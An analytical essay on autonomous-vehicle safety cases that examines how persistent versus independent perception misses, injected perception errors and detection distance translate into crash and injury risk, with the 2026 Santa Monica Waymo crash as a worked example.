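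A test on separate images gives a miss rate of 6.7 per cent whether the detector's misses are independent or persistent. If they are independent, the detector overlooks each car in about one frame out of 15. If they are persistent, it overlooks one car in 15 throughout the approach. Engineers therefore need recordings of whole approaches to tell the two apart.

The cause of a persistent miss doesn't affect the car's brakes or how often it meets stopped cars, and 0.48 seconds of lost braking is still enough to cause a crash in the worst case. An engineer who has established what 14 missed frames can do to a car with this planner and these brakes can therefore use the result for a persistent miss with a different cause. Estimating how often that miss occurs requires evidence about its particular cause.

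Even a very small number of unusual vehicles can make the estimate far too low. Suppose the detector misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000 throughout the approach, perhaps a trailer with an odd load, and its misses on the others are independent. The chance of the pattern in uncrowded scenes then rises to about 1 in 1,000, nearly 90 times the original estimate. The average miss rate rises only from 0.067 to 0.068, a change too small for a test on 1,479 frames to detect.

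The two causes differ even more than these figures indicate, because "14 or more misses" covers sequences with very different consequences. Fourteen misses scattered through the approach may do no harm, since the tracker drops a car only after nine in a row. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 0.067, a run of nine would occur on about one approach in 800 million. A car that the detector never sees produces an unbroken run every time. Given 14 or more misses, the true chance of a crash is therefore close to zero for independent misses and close to one for persistent ones, so the transfer condition fails. Salay and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the crash rate to 1, which is safe for any cause because the true rate cannot be higher. To apply an estimated crash rate to a new cause, an engineer would need a narrower pattern, such as a run of 14 misses.

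A cause that also reduces the tyres' grip, as rain can, changes the crash rate. If snow cut the car's hardest braking by a fifth, to 2.3 metres per second squared, the same physics would give a critical interruption of about 0.3 seconds, or three frames. The pattern would need only 12 misses, and with *p* still at 0.067 it would be about 20 times as likely. The safety case would therefore need a separate critical number of frames for snowy roads.

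### From the car's behaviour back to the error

The step from physics to "14 frames" is the hardest part to repeat for other situations, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima developed a method for it. Their STEAM model describes how errors over time lead to hazardous behaviour and then to harm, and their MoSAFE procedure applies the model to a particular car. MoSAFE starts with the car's behaviour, whatever its cause, and works back through the software to the errors that could produce it.

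In their example, the car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. The car normally brakes at 1 metre per second squared and can brake at up to 8. They interrupted the braking in a simple mathematical model and calculated the worst collision that each interruption could cause.

| Total time without braking | Highest impact speed | Highest severity class |
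|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 seconds | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 seconds | 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 seconds | 7.8 m/s (28 km/h) | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 seconds | 10.3 m/s (37 km/h) | S2 |
| 3.57 to 7.83 seconds | 15 m/s (54 km/h) | S3 |

The severity classes run from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for injuries that may be fatal. A car could lose braking in several short spells instead of one, and there are too many combinations to check each of them. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem that a single interruption can always replace several and produce a higher impact speed. In their example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds cause an impact at 6 metres per second, and one well-timed interruption of 2.39 seconds causes the same impact. Engineers who analyse only single interruptions will therefore not underestimate the danger.

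The next step is to find what could make the planner stop braking. In this model, the planner releases the brakes exactly when the tracker reports no vehicle ahead. The tracker can make up for some of the detector's misses but never adds any, so the detector must have missed the vehicle in at least as many frames as the car failed to brake. At ten frames a second, fewer than 19 misses in the 150 frames of the approach cannot cause a collision, and the same reasoning gives a higher threshold for each severity class.

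The procedure stops at the detector. Engineers can write down the logic of a planner or tracker and reason backwards through it, but they have no practical way to do that with a neural network. Instead, they test the network and estimate how often it produces each pattern.

The model also shows why it helps to sort errors by form. Suppose the software detects the stopped vehicle but misjudges its speed or distance, so the car brakes at only half the strength it should. The planner keeps recalculating as the gap closes, and the car brakes harder towards the end. It overshoots its stopping point by less than 2 metres and still stops short of the vehicle, because the planned gap was 5 metres. A persistent error in braking strength is therefore much less dangerous here than a persistent missed detection, whatever caused either error.

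To check the method, Czarnecki and Kuwajima adjusted the model to match a real automated driving system and removed detections from that system's software in a detailed simulator. The model predicted that up to 16 missed frames in a row would be safe. In the simulator, 23 misses caused no collisions in 100 runs, 24 caused collisions in 17 per cent of runs, and 27 caused one in every run. The model was too cautious mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible while the detection was missing. Excess caution is acceptable in a safety case. It is less certain that 23 misses are safe, because 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent.

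That system stops within 56 frames, so the pattern to prevent is 24 or more misses out of 56. If misses are independent and the miss rate is 0.067, the chance of this is about 3 in 100 trillion, compared with 1.15 in 100,000 for 14 or more misses out of 55. Software that tolerates more missed frames therefore protects very well against independent misses. It does not help when the detector cannot see a particular vehicle at all, and the chance of that is 0.067 under either threshold.

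### Whether engineers need to know the cause

ISO 21448 asks manufacturers to identify the triggering conditions behind hazardous behaviour. Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that this is always feasible, or that a safety case needs it. A network may miss an object because of its surroundings, or because of some quality of the image that nobody can describe. To prove that one feature was responsible, engineers would need a second image that differed only in that feature, and often they cannot make one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose instead that engineers divide driving into categories, such as types of vehicle, road and weather, and measure how often the hazardous pattern occurs in each. They accept that knowing the trigger would help with repairs and make the safety case stronger.

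This kind of safety case is convincing as long as engineers measure the whole pattern of misses. If they measure the miss rate on single frames and multiply, as in the stopped-car example, they have to assume how one miss relates to the next, which depends on the cause. Measuring the pattern avoids that assumption but takes much more data. To show at 95 per cent confidence that the pattern occurs on no more than 1.15 approaches in 100,000, engineers would need about 260,000 recorded approaches in which it never occurs. At one approach every 500 metres, that is 130,000 km of driving, and engineers would have to run all the recordings through the detector again after retraining it.

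Dividing the data into categories makes each sample smaller. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) sorted 1,000 images from a public driving dataset by conditions that make pedestrians hard to detect. Only two images counted as night scenes and three as glare. Even if a detector found every pedestrian in the three glare images, its true failure rate on such images could be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

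Hüger's remedy is to choose test images by risk instead of at random. Among 200 images chosen this way, 98.5 per cent contained a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34 per cent of 200 random ones. This is a good way to discover what a detector misses, but it gives little indication of how often a car will meet such cases, because the images are not a fair sample of driving. It also did not help with glare, because the chosen set contained no glare images. A manufacturer could use a search like this to find unusual vehicles that the detector always misses, and ordinary driving records to estimate how common those vehicles are.

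### What one worked example can support

Salay and colleagues completed the calculation for only one situation and left the allowance for all others blank. Their limit of 2.2 in 10 million therefore covers only one hazard on clear summer days, not the car as a whole. They also assumed that if the software detected the stopped car, it would get everything else about it right, so the calculation would not have counted an error like the changing labels in Tempe. The template can include such patterns, but engineers would have to define each one and find out which sequences are dangerous.

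The calculation also treats every crash as equally serious. Salay and colleagues suggest making the argument separately for each severity class, since the number of missed frames needed for a crash depends on speed. Using the thresholds in the MoSAFE example, a manufacturer might accept a higher rate of 19-frame patterns, which can cause a light impact, than of 36-frame patterns, which can cause a fatal one.

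MoSAFE covers a somewhat wider range of cases. Czarnecki and Kuwajima modelled six situations and four kinds of hazardous behaviour, including accelerating when the car should not and failing to give way at a stop sign, but their simulator check covered only lost braking behind a stationary vehicle. They expect that complicated interactions between road users, or hard manoeuvres to avoid a collision, will often be too complex to solve on paper, and that engineers will have to search for dangerous sequences in simulation.

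Both methods assume that the rest of the car works as designed. That assumption suits a functional insufficiency in the detector, but a fault such as an overloaded computer could delay the planner as well as the detections, and the car might then crash after fewer missed frames. Salay and colleagues allow engineers to add a failure rate for a part such as the camera, but the engineers would also need to check whether the fault changes how the car responds to the same error.

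Czarnecki and Kuwajima also state that their backward reasoning does not work for systems made mainly of neural networks that exchange numbers people cannot interpret, because setting requirements for such numbers is difficult. For cars of that design, a manufacturer would have to base more of its safety case on the behaviour of the whole system.

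## Simulations that inject the error without its cause

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked their calculations by deleting detections from a driving system's software and counting the collisions that followed. This is called *error injection*: engineers deliberately corrupt the information that reaches the driving software, usually in simulation, and observe what the car does. If they corrupt it between perception and planning, they do not need glare, a broken sensor or a badly trained network to produce the error. They can remove a car from the list of objects that the planner receives. They can repeat the same error thousands of times without knowing what might cause it on a real road, but because the test leaves out the cause, they cannot learn from it whether the cause would have made a difference.

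### Where to put the error

Engineers can also inject faults further upstream, by blurring a camera image, removing points from a lidar scan, or changing some of the stored numbers in a neural network. These tests cover perception as well as planning, but in many runs the detector finds the car anyway, so engineers learn nothing about the planner. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, dealt with this by searching for scenes that the detector handles badly. In a simulator that generates camera and lidar data, they repeatedly altered the obstacles in the scene to expose weaknesses in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Some of the resulting perception errors led to collisions.

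Generating sensor data is slow, and simulated images differ from real ones. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) estimates that simulation takes about ten times as long with images as without them. A faster alternative is a *perception error model*, a program that takes the true positions of everything in the simulation and returns the flawed list that a real detector might have produced. The program has to make the same error as the detector in the same traffic situation, but it doesn't have to work the same way.

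Such a model predicts errors from a few variables its designers choose, such as how far away an obstacle is, what type it is and how much of it is hidden. If they leave out the angle of the sun, the model averages over glare and good light. The choice of variables therefore determines which causes can affect the predicted errors.

### Modelling how a detector fails

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, bypassed Apollo's own perception and fed its planner from an error model. They described the planner's input as

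reported objects = real objects + error

and let the error depend on where an object is relative to the car, on what has happened in the preceding moments, and on conditions such as fog. In one group of tests, the car caught up with another vehicle and followed it to a red light, while the model made that vehicle disappear at random. One setting controlled the share of time for which the vehicle was missing, and another controlled the average length of each disappearance, up to 10 seconds.

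Two settings let the researchers change how long each miss lasted without changing the average miss rate. As the stopped-car calculation showed, the length of a miss can determine whether it is harmless or causes a crash. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) later fitted error models to real driving data for a camera, a lidar and the two combined. They also concluded that the usual accuracy scores are a poor guide to safety.

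*Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of imitating a real system's errors. The simplest assumed perfect perception, so it never tested whether a car would brake hard for an object that doesn't exist. Others shifted each object's position at random and deleted some objects at the real detector's average miss rate. The best was a neural network that received an overhead map of the scene, including the areas hidden from the car, and learned from real examples what the system would report. Unlike random deletion, it could reproduce the system's tendency to miss a pedestrian who is mostly hidden.

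Error models have since become a common engineering tool. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) gives an example of an error model that misses objects much as the real lidar detector does. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) uses models of missed detections and measurement noise to analyse and design the controller.

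### From error rates to crash rates

An error model shows what a planner does with bad information. To turn an error rate into a crash rate, engineers also need the exposure. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, researchers at Intel and the driving-technology company Mobileye multiply the two rates:

crash rate = rate of dangerous perception errors × chance of being in a situation where such an error causes a crash

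They estimated the second factor from 150 hours of German motorway traffic filmed by drone. For three speed ranges between 80 and 180 km/h, they multiplied the share of time that cars spend in the range by the share of that time in which they are close behind a braking or slower vehicle:

0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 = 0.199

On these figures, about one dangerous miss in five ends in a crash. Drivers on German motorways cause roughly one accident with serious or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours. To keep to one per 100,000 hours, a car could have at most one dangerous miss every 20,000 hours.

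The researchers then tested PointPillars, the lidar detector that Salay and colleagues used in their safety case, on 1.4 hours of recorded driving. It had three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. Counting each frame as a separate error gives about 12 errors an hour and a serious crash every 25 minutes. Counting each miss once gives 2.1 errors an hour and a crash about every 2.3 hours. The estimated crash rate therefore changes about sixfold depending on how engineers count a lasting error. Neither figure describes a commercial robotaxi, which would combine several sensors. The researchers planned to include duration in later work.

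Their formula also makes two assumptions about causes. It treats perception errors and dangerous situations as independent, although fog, for instance, could make both more common. It also adds errors from hardware, such as a bit flipped by radiation, to errors from badly trained networks, then multiplies the total by a single chance of a crash. That step is valid only if a miss has the same consequences whether the hardware or the network caused it, which is the transfer condition.

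In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) also modelled how long an error lasts and where it happens. In their model, a car moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, is travelling faster than 15 metres per second, and needs to brake. Each time it needs to brake, the software may overlook the hazard for a short period, averaging 0.8 seconds in fast driving between intersections. The same chance of overlooking a hazard raised the probability of a serious accident more between intersections than at them, but the effect on minor accidents at low speed was greater at intersections.

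Popov and colleagues could use traffic data to estimate how often cars change state, but not how often a late detection ends in an accident. In one set of calculations, they assumed that the car's response was twice as likely to fail after a late detection as after a timely one. Error injection is a way to measure numbers like that.

### Errors that change the plan

An error that could be fatal in one place may not affect the car at all in another. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a system that raises an alarm only when an error makes the car's current plan more dangerous. Its designers, at MIT, NVIDIA and two other universities, compare the scene that the software reports with a plausible version of the real one. If A is the danger of the plan in the reported scene and B its danger in the plausible scene, they estimate

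P(B > limit | A ≤ limit)

which is the chance that the plan is too dangerous in reality, given that it looks acceptable to the software.

They tested the idea by injecting errors into 100 simulated scenarios. Some errors removed an object or added an imaginary one. Others gave an object the wrong speed, size or orientation, changed the colour of a traffic light, or put the car in the wrong place on its map. Only 24 scenarios ended in a collision. In 40 scenarios, the missing or imaginary object was deliberately placed outside the car's path.

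Their system raised an alarm before 22 of the 24 collisions, on average 4.7 seconds ahead. It also raised an alarm in five scenarios that ended safely. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were justified with the share of collisions detected, was 0.86, compared with 0.43 for the better of the two existing methods they tried. The comparison favours any method that uses the plausible scene, because the designers made that scene by adding small errors to the truth, with positions typically within about 20 centimetres of the real ones. A real car would have to work out what it had missed from its other sensors.

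The 76 scenarios without a collision are the more useful result for the question of transfer, because they show that analysts can predict little about the outcome from the form of an error unless they also specify the traffic and the car's plan. More recent research starts from the same premise. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates each error by the effort the car would need to avoid a collision, and *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) adds hypothetical objects to the planner's input to find which unseen objects would matter.

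### Eighteen thousand crossings

The largest of these experiments to make a claim about causes is by Nascimento and colleagues (*IEEE Access*, November 2026). They call the injected errors *hallucinations*, by analogy with the false but plausible output of language models. They wanted a test that works for any car, whichever sensor or software has failed.

In their simulation, a self-driving car starts 250 metres from a junction without traffic lights. It has to cross a one-way street where five cars with right of way are approaching. Those cars start about 270 metres from the junction and accelerate to at most 54 km/h. The self-driving car's controller predicts when the junction will be empty, picks the nearest gap it can reach without speeding, and uses the throttle and brake to arrive in the middle of that gap. A run ends when the car crosses safely, collides, or stops for good because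 it finds no gap.

Between the perception and control software, the researchers inserted a module that could produce six types of error:

- **Missed detection:** one chosen car disappears from the list.
- **Blind region:** every car within a strip 40, 50 or 60 degrees wide on the left, where the traffic comes from, disappears.
- **Phantom perception:** the list includes a car that does not exist.
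- **Angular drift:** all the cars appear rotated by 5 to 25 degrees to the left or right, as if a camera had shifted.
- **Linear drift:** every car's distance from the junction is wrong by the same proportion, up to 100 per cent either way.
- **Latency:** the information arrives 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late.

Each error had a set probability of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 per cent. For a "permanent" error, the module randomly selected at the start of the run whether the error would be present throughout or not at all. For an "intermittent" error, it made a new random selection in every control cycle, about 69 times a second. The combinations gave 200 conditions, with around 50 runs of each. After discarding invalid runs, Nascimento and colleagues had 9,661 runs with the module on and 8,695 baseline runs with it off. All runs included ordinary sensor noise, so the baseline car also crashed occasionally.

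They reported the results as *odds ratios*. The odds of a collision are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without. The published baseline odds are rounded to 0.01, but the margin of error implies about 0.013, or roughly 112 collisions in 8,695 runs. With the module on, the odds were about 0.040. Dividing these odds by the baseline odds gives an odds ratio of 3.09 before rounding. Because collisions were rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so the chance of a collision also roughly tripled. The two ratios differ when events are common. For example, an odds ratio of 3 raises a 50 per cent risk to 75 per cent.

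| Injected error | Odds ratio against baseline | 95% confidence interval | Approximate share of runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 1.3% |
| Missed detection | 5.20 | 3.91 to 6.88 | 6.3% |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 3.69 to 6.54 | 6.0% |
| Angular drift | 2.52 | 1.94 to 3.27 | 3.2% |
| Phantom perception | 2.23 | 1.53 to 3.17 | 2.8% |
| Latency | 1.81 | 1.11 to 2.81 | 2.3% |
| Linear drift | 1.46 | 0.68 to 2.74 | 1.9% |
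| All types together | 3.09 | 2.51 to 3.85 | 3.9% |

The errors that hide a car completely were the most dangerous. Linear drift was the only error type without a statistically significant effect, as the interval for its odds ratio includes 1. This is only weak evidence that linear drift is harmless, because the estimate rests on about nine collisions, compared with about six expected at the baseline rate. The single odds ratio also combines both directions of drift, and half of the possible drifts make cars look further away than they are while half make them look closer.

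The ranking takes no account of how often each error occurs on real roads.

### What one odds ratio can hide

Each figure in the table averages over quite different errors, most clearly in which car was affected. When the module removed the first crossing car or added a phantom based on it, the odds of a collision were 6.09 times the baseline. The figure was 5.00 for the second car and 0.24 for the third, so altering the third car made a collision less likely. Nascimento and colleagues attribute the difference to the layout of the test and expect it to change with the cars' starting speeds or positions. The 0.24 is based on about three collisions, compared with about 12 expected at the baseline rate. The comparison also pools missed and phantom cars, although removing a car and adding one should often have opposite effects.

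The direction of rotation mattered as well. A 25-degree rotation to the right gave an odds ratio of 7.23, the highest for any setting, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. An engineer who knew only that "angular drift" multiplies the odds by 2.52 would underestimate the effect of some camera misalignments and overestimate the effect of others.

For latency, the odds ratio was 0.65 with a delay of 0.29 seconds, not significantly different from the baseline, and 3.00 with a delay of 0.58 seconds. A crossing car at top speed covers 4.4 metres in the shorter delay and 8.7 metres in the longer one. In the baseline runs, the closest car was 8.6 metres away on average, so the longer delay could shift a car's perceived position by about that whole distance. That may explain why doubling the delay much more than doubled the harm.

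Permanent errors gave an odds ratio of 3.86 and intermittent ones 2.34, but both figures should be interpreted with care. The five probabilities average 18 per cent, so about 82 per cent of the "permanent" runs contained no injected error. If those runs crashed at the baseline rate, the runs that did contain a permanent error must have crashed about 20 per cent of the time, roughly 16 times the baseline rate. The published 3.86 therefore greatly understates how dangerous a lasting error was in this test.

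The intermittent errors were unlike most real intermittent faults. The module made a new random draw every 14.5 milliseconds, so even with a 50 per cent chance of missing a car on each draw, a missed car typically reappeared within three hundredths of a second. In Salay and colleagues' example, a car had to lose braking for 0.48 seconds to crash, which would take 33 consecutive misses here. The chance of that from any given starting point is about one in nine billion. A fault caused by a loose connector or a patch of glare can easily last longer than 0.48 seconds.

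Longer gaps in detection have much clearer effects. In a separate simulation, *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found that when the vehicle ahead vanished for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. Collisions were less common in stop-and-go traffic, but the cars came within a metre of each other in about a third of those runs.

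### A result that the injected errors cannot explain

Nascimento and colleagues also measured how close the self-driving car came to the nearest crossing car. With the module on, the average gap fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. They interpret this as a loss of safety margin that crash counts would not show, and therefore argue that linear drift is a hidden danger.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. The gap shrank by 1.62 metres when the error probability was 1 per cent and by 1.52 metres when it was 25 per cent, so raising the probability 25-fold did not increase the effect. Permanent errors reduced the average gap by 1.73 metres, although only about 18 per cent of the runs contained an error. If the other runs had kept the baseline gap, the runs with an error would have had to come 9.5 metres closer on average, which is more than the 8.62 metres available. Some other difference between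 the runs with the module on and those with it off must have contributed, perhaps in how the simulation ran.

The collision results are more believable, because the odds of collision rose with the amount of error. The odds ratio was 0.64 at 1 per cent and 1.00 at 5 per cent, neither significantly different from the baseline, so switching the module on does not seem to have caused collisions by itself. The ratio then rose to 2.36, 3.47 and 8.53 at the three higher settings. Even so, the unexplained difference between the two sets of runs is a reason to trust the ranking of the errors more than the exact ratios. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many errors actually occurred in each run, which would help to explain the difference.

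### Does the result apply whatever the cause?

Nascimento and colleagues argue that engineers can use their method to assess an error before anyone understands its cause, and for any kind of sensor or software. This is sound as a claim about how to run tests. To see what a car does when a crossing vehicle vanishes from its list of detected objects, engineers can remove the vehicle from the list and observe the car's response.

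The simulation cannot show that the measured consequences apply to every cause. It contains no causes, so two missed detections cannot differ by cause. If the planner receives the same list of detected objects, the run is the same whether the error is attributed to glare or a software flaw. The experiment assumes the transfer condition, so no result could have counted against it.

On the road, the cause of an error can affect the outcome in ways that the simulation leaves out. The simulation did not include the effects of weather on the road or brakes. The latency runs delayed only the information, but an overloaded computer could also slow the controller. The missed-detection setting removed exactly one car, but a failing lidar is likely to lose several cars at once and misplace others.

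Nascimento and colleagues say that their odds ratios are specific to their junction and controller, and that only their list of error types and their method of injecting them should carry over. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) supports their caution about the controller. It compared two planners in the same simulated events and gave both the true positions of the objects in view of the cameras. One succeeded in 89.7 per cent of events and the other in 56.8 per cent. If planners differ that much with correct information, we can expect them to differ in how they cope with a missing car too. An odds ratio from one planner is therefore a poor estimate for another, even when the error and its cause are identical.

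The controller in the crossing experiment was also unusually simple. It looked for one gap, aimed for the middle of it, and controlled only the throttle and brake during the crossing. A commercial system might remember a car that had just vanished, or slow down because its sensors disagreed. Such defences could make the cause matter more, because only some causes would trigger them. If glare hides a car from the camera but the lidar still detects it, the software can respond to the disagreement. There may be no disagreement to respond to if a flaw in the tracker deletes the car after the sensor data have been combined.

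### An experiment that would test it

A proper test would produce the same error in several ways and compare what follows. Engineers could run a complete driving system in a simulator that generates camera and lidar data, and have it approach a crossing car. They would make the system miss that car because of low sun in one run, a bug planted in the tracking software in another, and a body shape absent from the training data in a third. In every run they would record the list of objects that reached the planner in each frame, and whether the self-driving car crashed.

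Next, the engineers would repeat each run from the same starting point with good light, sound software and an ordinary vehicle, and inject the recorded errors at the same moments. If the cause acts only through the list of objects, each replay should end the same way as the original run. If the original runs crashed noticeably more often than the replays, the cause must also have affected the outcome in some other way. The engineers could then compare glare with the tracker bug directly, using only runs with the same misperception pattern.

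The experiment should include some causes that ought to fail the test, such as rain that also wets the road or an overloaded computer that also slows the planner. If the replays matched those originals, the comparison would be too crude to detect the effects of the cause. Engineers would also need to run the same error-free approach several times, because a simulation with random timing can produce different results from the same start.

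The number of runs needed to compare two causes is manageable. Suppose a missed car leads to a collision in 20 per cent of runs for one cause and 25 per cent for another. About 1,100 runs for each cause would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Nascimento and colleagues ran more than 16 times that number. The expense would come from generating realistic sensor data, which error injection avoids.

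### The closest existing evidence

None of the experiments described here makes this comparison for a self-driving car, though some come close. Wong and colleagues compared a planner's behavior on a real system's output with its behavior on their imitation of that output, and found the imitation realistic enough for testing planners. This supports the premise of error models, that the planner's input is what matters. But they did not sort the real errors by cause, so the average could have hidden a rare cause with unusual consequences.

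The tools for a direct test already exist. Pham and colleagues caused real perception errors in Apollo and followed them through to collisions, while Piazzoni and colleagues injected errors directly into Apollo's planner. Both used the LGSVL simulator, but with different versions of Apollo. Recording the errors from an experiment like Pham's and injecting them in one like Piazzoni's would come close to the test described above.

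Researchers have made such comparisons for ordinary software. *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, by Natella, Winter and colleagues, reviews two earlier studies that injected errors into programs including the Linux operating system and a database. Some tests corrupted the data passing between a component and the rest of the program, while others put faults inside the component and let the consequences spread. The two methods produced different proportions of crashes and wrong results. For example, corrupting the calls that programs make to Linux did not reproduce the effects of faults in its device drivers.

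The earlier studies may have found different outcomes because they compared different errors, an explanation supported by the work of Natella and colleagues. They planted more than 10,000 bugs in components of ten programs and recorded how each component's output changed. The bugs often corrupted large amounts of data, and most of the wrong values were off by only a small amount. Testers had usually injected something else, such as a single flipped bit or an extreme value. If the errors did differ, the outcomes are not evidence against the transfer condition, which covers only cases in which the error is the same.

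The same mismatch could arise in tests of self-driving cars. An engineer who deletes one car from a perfect list, or makes it flicker 69 times a second, may be measuring the consequences of an error that no real cause produces. The results would be correct for the simulated error but misleading for glare, a dirty sensor or a software flaw. Engineers can reduce that risk by taking the injected errors from recordings of real failures, or from models fitted to them as Wong and colleagues did, but this requires someone to have recorded the failures first.

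## How severity is assessed when an object is missed or seen late

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Parents were dropping off their children at the time, about 8:30 a.m. The car was heading north on 24th Street at 17 mph (27 km/h), past five vehicles queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round the front and hurried across the road. A Chevrolet Suburban, the vehicle ahead in the queue, hid her from the Waymo. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

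Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that, in Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account that draws on video from the car and a school camera, agrees on the 17 mph, the braking and the minor injuries. It gives no impact speed or detection time, so Waymo is the only source for those. It puts the crash in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone.

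If Waymo's account is right, the perception software made no mistake, because no sensor on the car could have detected the girl sooner. But the car would have braked at the same point and hit her at the same speed if she had been standing in plain view and the software had overlooked her until the car was equally close.

### From detection distance to impact speed

Suppose a car travelling at speed v0 detects a person at distance d. A delay t passes before the brakes take hold, and in that time the car covers a distance v0·t at full speed. It then has d − v0·t left in which to brake. Braking at a constant deceleration a over a distance s reduces the square of the speed by 2as, so the impact speed is

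v = √(v0² − 2a(d − v0·t))

If the quantity under the root is zero or negative, the car stops in time. If d is shorter than v0·t, the car hits the person at speed v0, before it starts to brake.

Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published d, t or a for Santa Monica, but plausible values come close to Waymo's figure. Assume a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared. At 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, the car covers 2.28 metres during the delay. If it detects the person at 6 metres, the impact speed is

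√(7.6² − 2 × 7 × (6 − 2.28)) = 2.4 m/s, or about 5 mph

and if it detects the person at 4 metres, the impact speed is

√(7.6² − 2 × 7 × (4 − 2.28)) = 5.8 m/s, or about 13 mph.

At 6.4 metres or more, the car would not hit the person. Being 40 centimetres late therefore adds 5 mph to the impact speed, and being another 2 metres late adds 8 mph more.

Waymo's comparison puts the impact at 6 mph for its car and 14 mph for a model human driver. By the same arithmetic, if both brake equally hard, the human starts braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car. On these assumptions, the model human starts braking 0.6 seconds after the girl appears, which is fast. A driver who took a full second to react would have hit her at 17 mph without braking.

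The formula treats the person as standing still, but the girl was crossing from the car's left. The car hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost cleared its path. Slightly earlier or harder braking might have let her get across, as the pedestrian did in most of Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash.

### The speed before the child appeared

Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's comparison begins only when the child becomes visible. The model human is already driving 17 mph at that moment, because the model imitates a driver's reaction to a hazard but not the approach to it. Koopman argues that a careful person would already have slowed down around the children and double-parked cars of a school drop-off.

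The formula strongly supports this objection. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square of the speed by 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than the 15² = 225 needed to stop from 15 mph. So with the same delay and braking, Waymo's car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had kept to the 15 mph limit that applied 12 metres earlier. On the values assumed above, the slower-reacting human would have stopped in time from 12 mph.

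Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 3,067 Waymo cars to examine whether the car in the crash showed appropriate caution so close to a school, whether it kept to speed limits, how it reacted, and what it did after the impact. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that Waymo should release the video, including what the child was doing before she emerged. That footage might show whether the car had any earlier sign of her.

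Waymo (2026) has since published a newer model of a competent human driver with the Delft University of Technology. It can simulate a driver who avoids a conflict by anticipating the risk, as well as one who reacts to the conflict. Applying it to the Santa Monica crash would give a fairer comparison than the 14 mph figure. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders could try this if they had the crash data.

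### From impact speed to injury

Engineers convert an impact speed into a probability of injury with an injury-risk curve, which they fit to past crashes. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, used 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Databases like theirs contain too many severe crashes, so they weighted the cases to match national figures. For an average pedestrian and an average vehicle, their formula reduces to

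P(serious or fatal injury) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.460 − 0.091(v − 42.79)))

where v is the impact speed in km/h. "Serious" means at least 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 for minor injuries to 6 for injuries beyond treatment.

Three Waymo researchers published a simpler curve, adapted from German crash data, that depends on speed alone (Campolettano, Scanlon and Victor, in *Representative Pedestrian Collision Injury Risk Distributions for a Dense-Urban US ODD*). The two curves give these risks for an adult:

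| Impact speed | Where it arose | Serious or fatal injury, Monfort and Mueller | Serious or fatal injury, Campolettano and colleagues | Death, Monfort and Mueller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mph | Santa Monica, Waymo's upper limit | 3% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 14 mph | Santa Monica, Waymo's model human | 9% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 21 mph | Tempe, with braking rules like Uber's later ones | 22% | 14% | 1% |
| 30 mph | – | 51% | 32% | 7% |
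| 39 mph | Tempe, actual impact | 80% | 58% | 30% |

The American and German risk curves agree at low speed and diverge at 30 mph, mainly because American vehicles are taller. When Monfort and Mueller calculated the risk for a vehicle the height of an ordinary car, their results were close to the German ones. As speed increased from 15 to 35 mph, the risk of serious injury rose from 9 to 52 per cent for a car of median height and from 11 to 91 per cent for a pickup truck. A severity estimate for one robotaxi may therefore be wrong for a taller one, even if both detect a pedestrian at the same distance.

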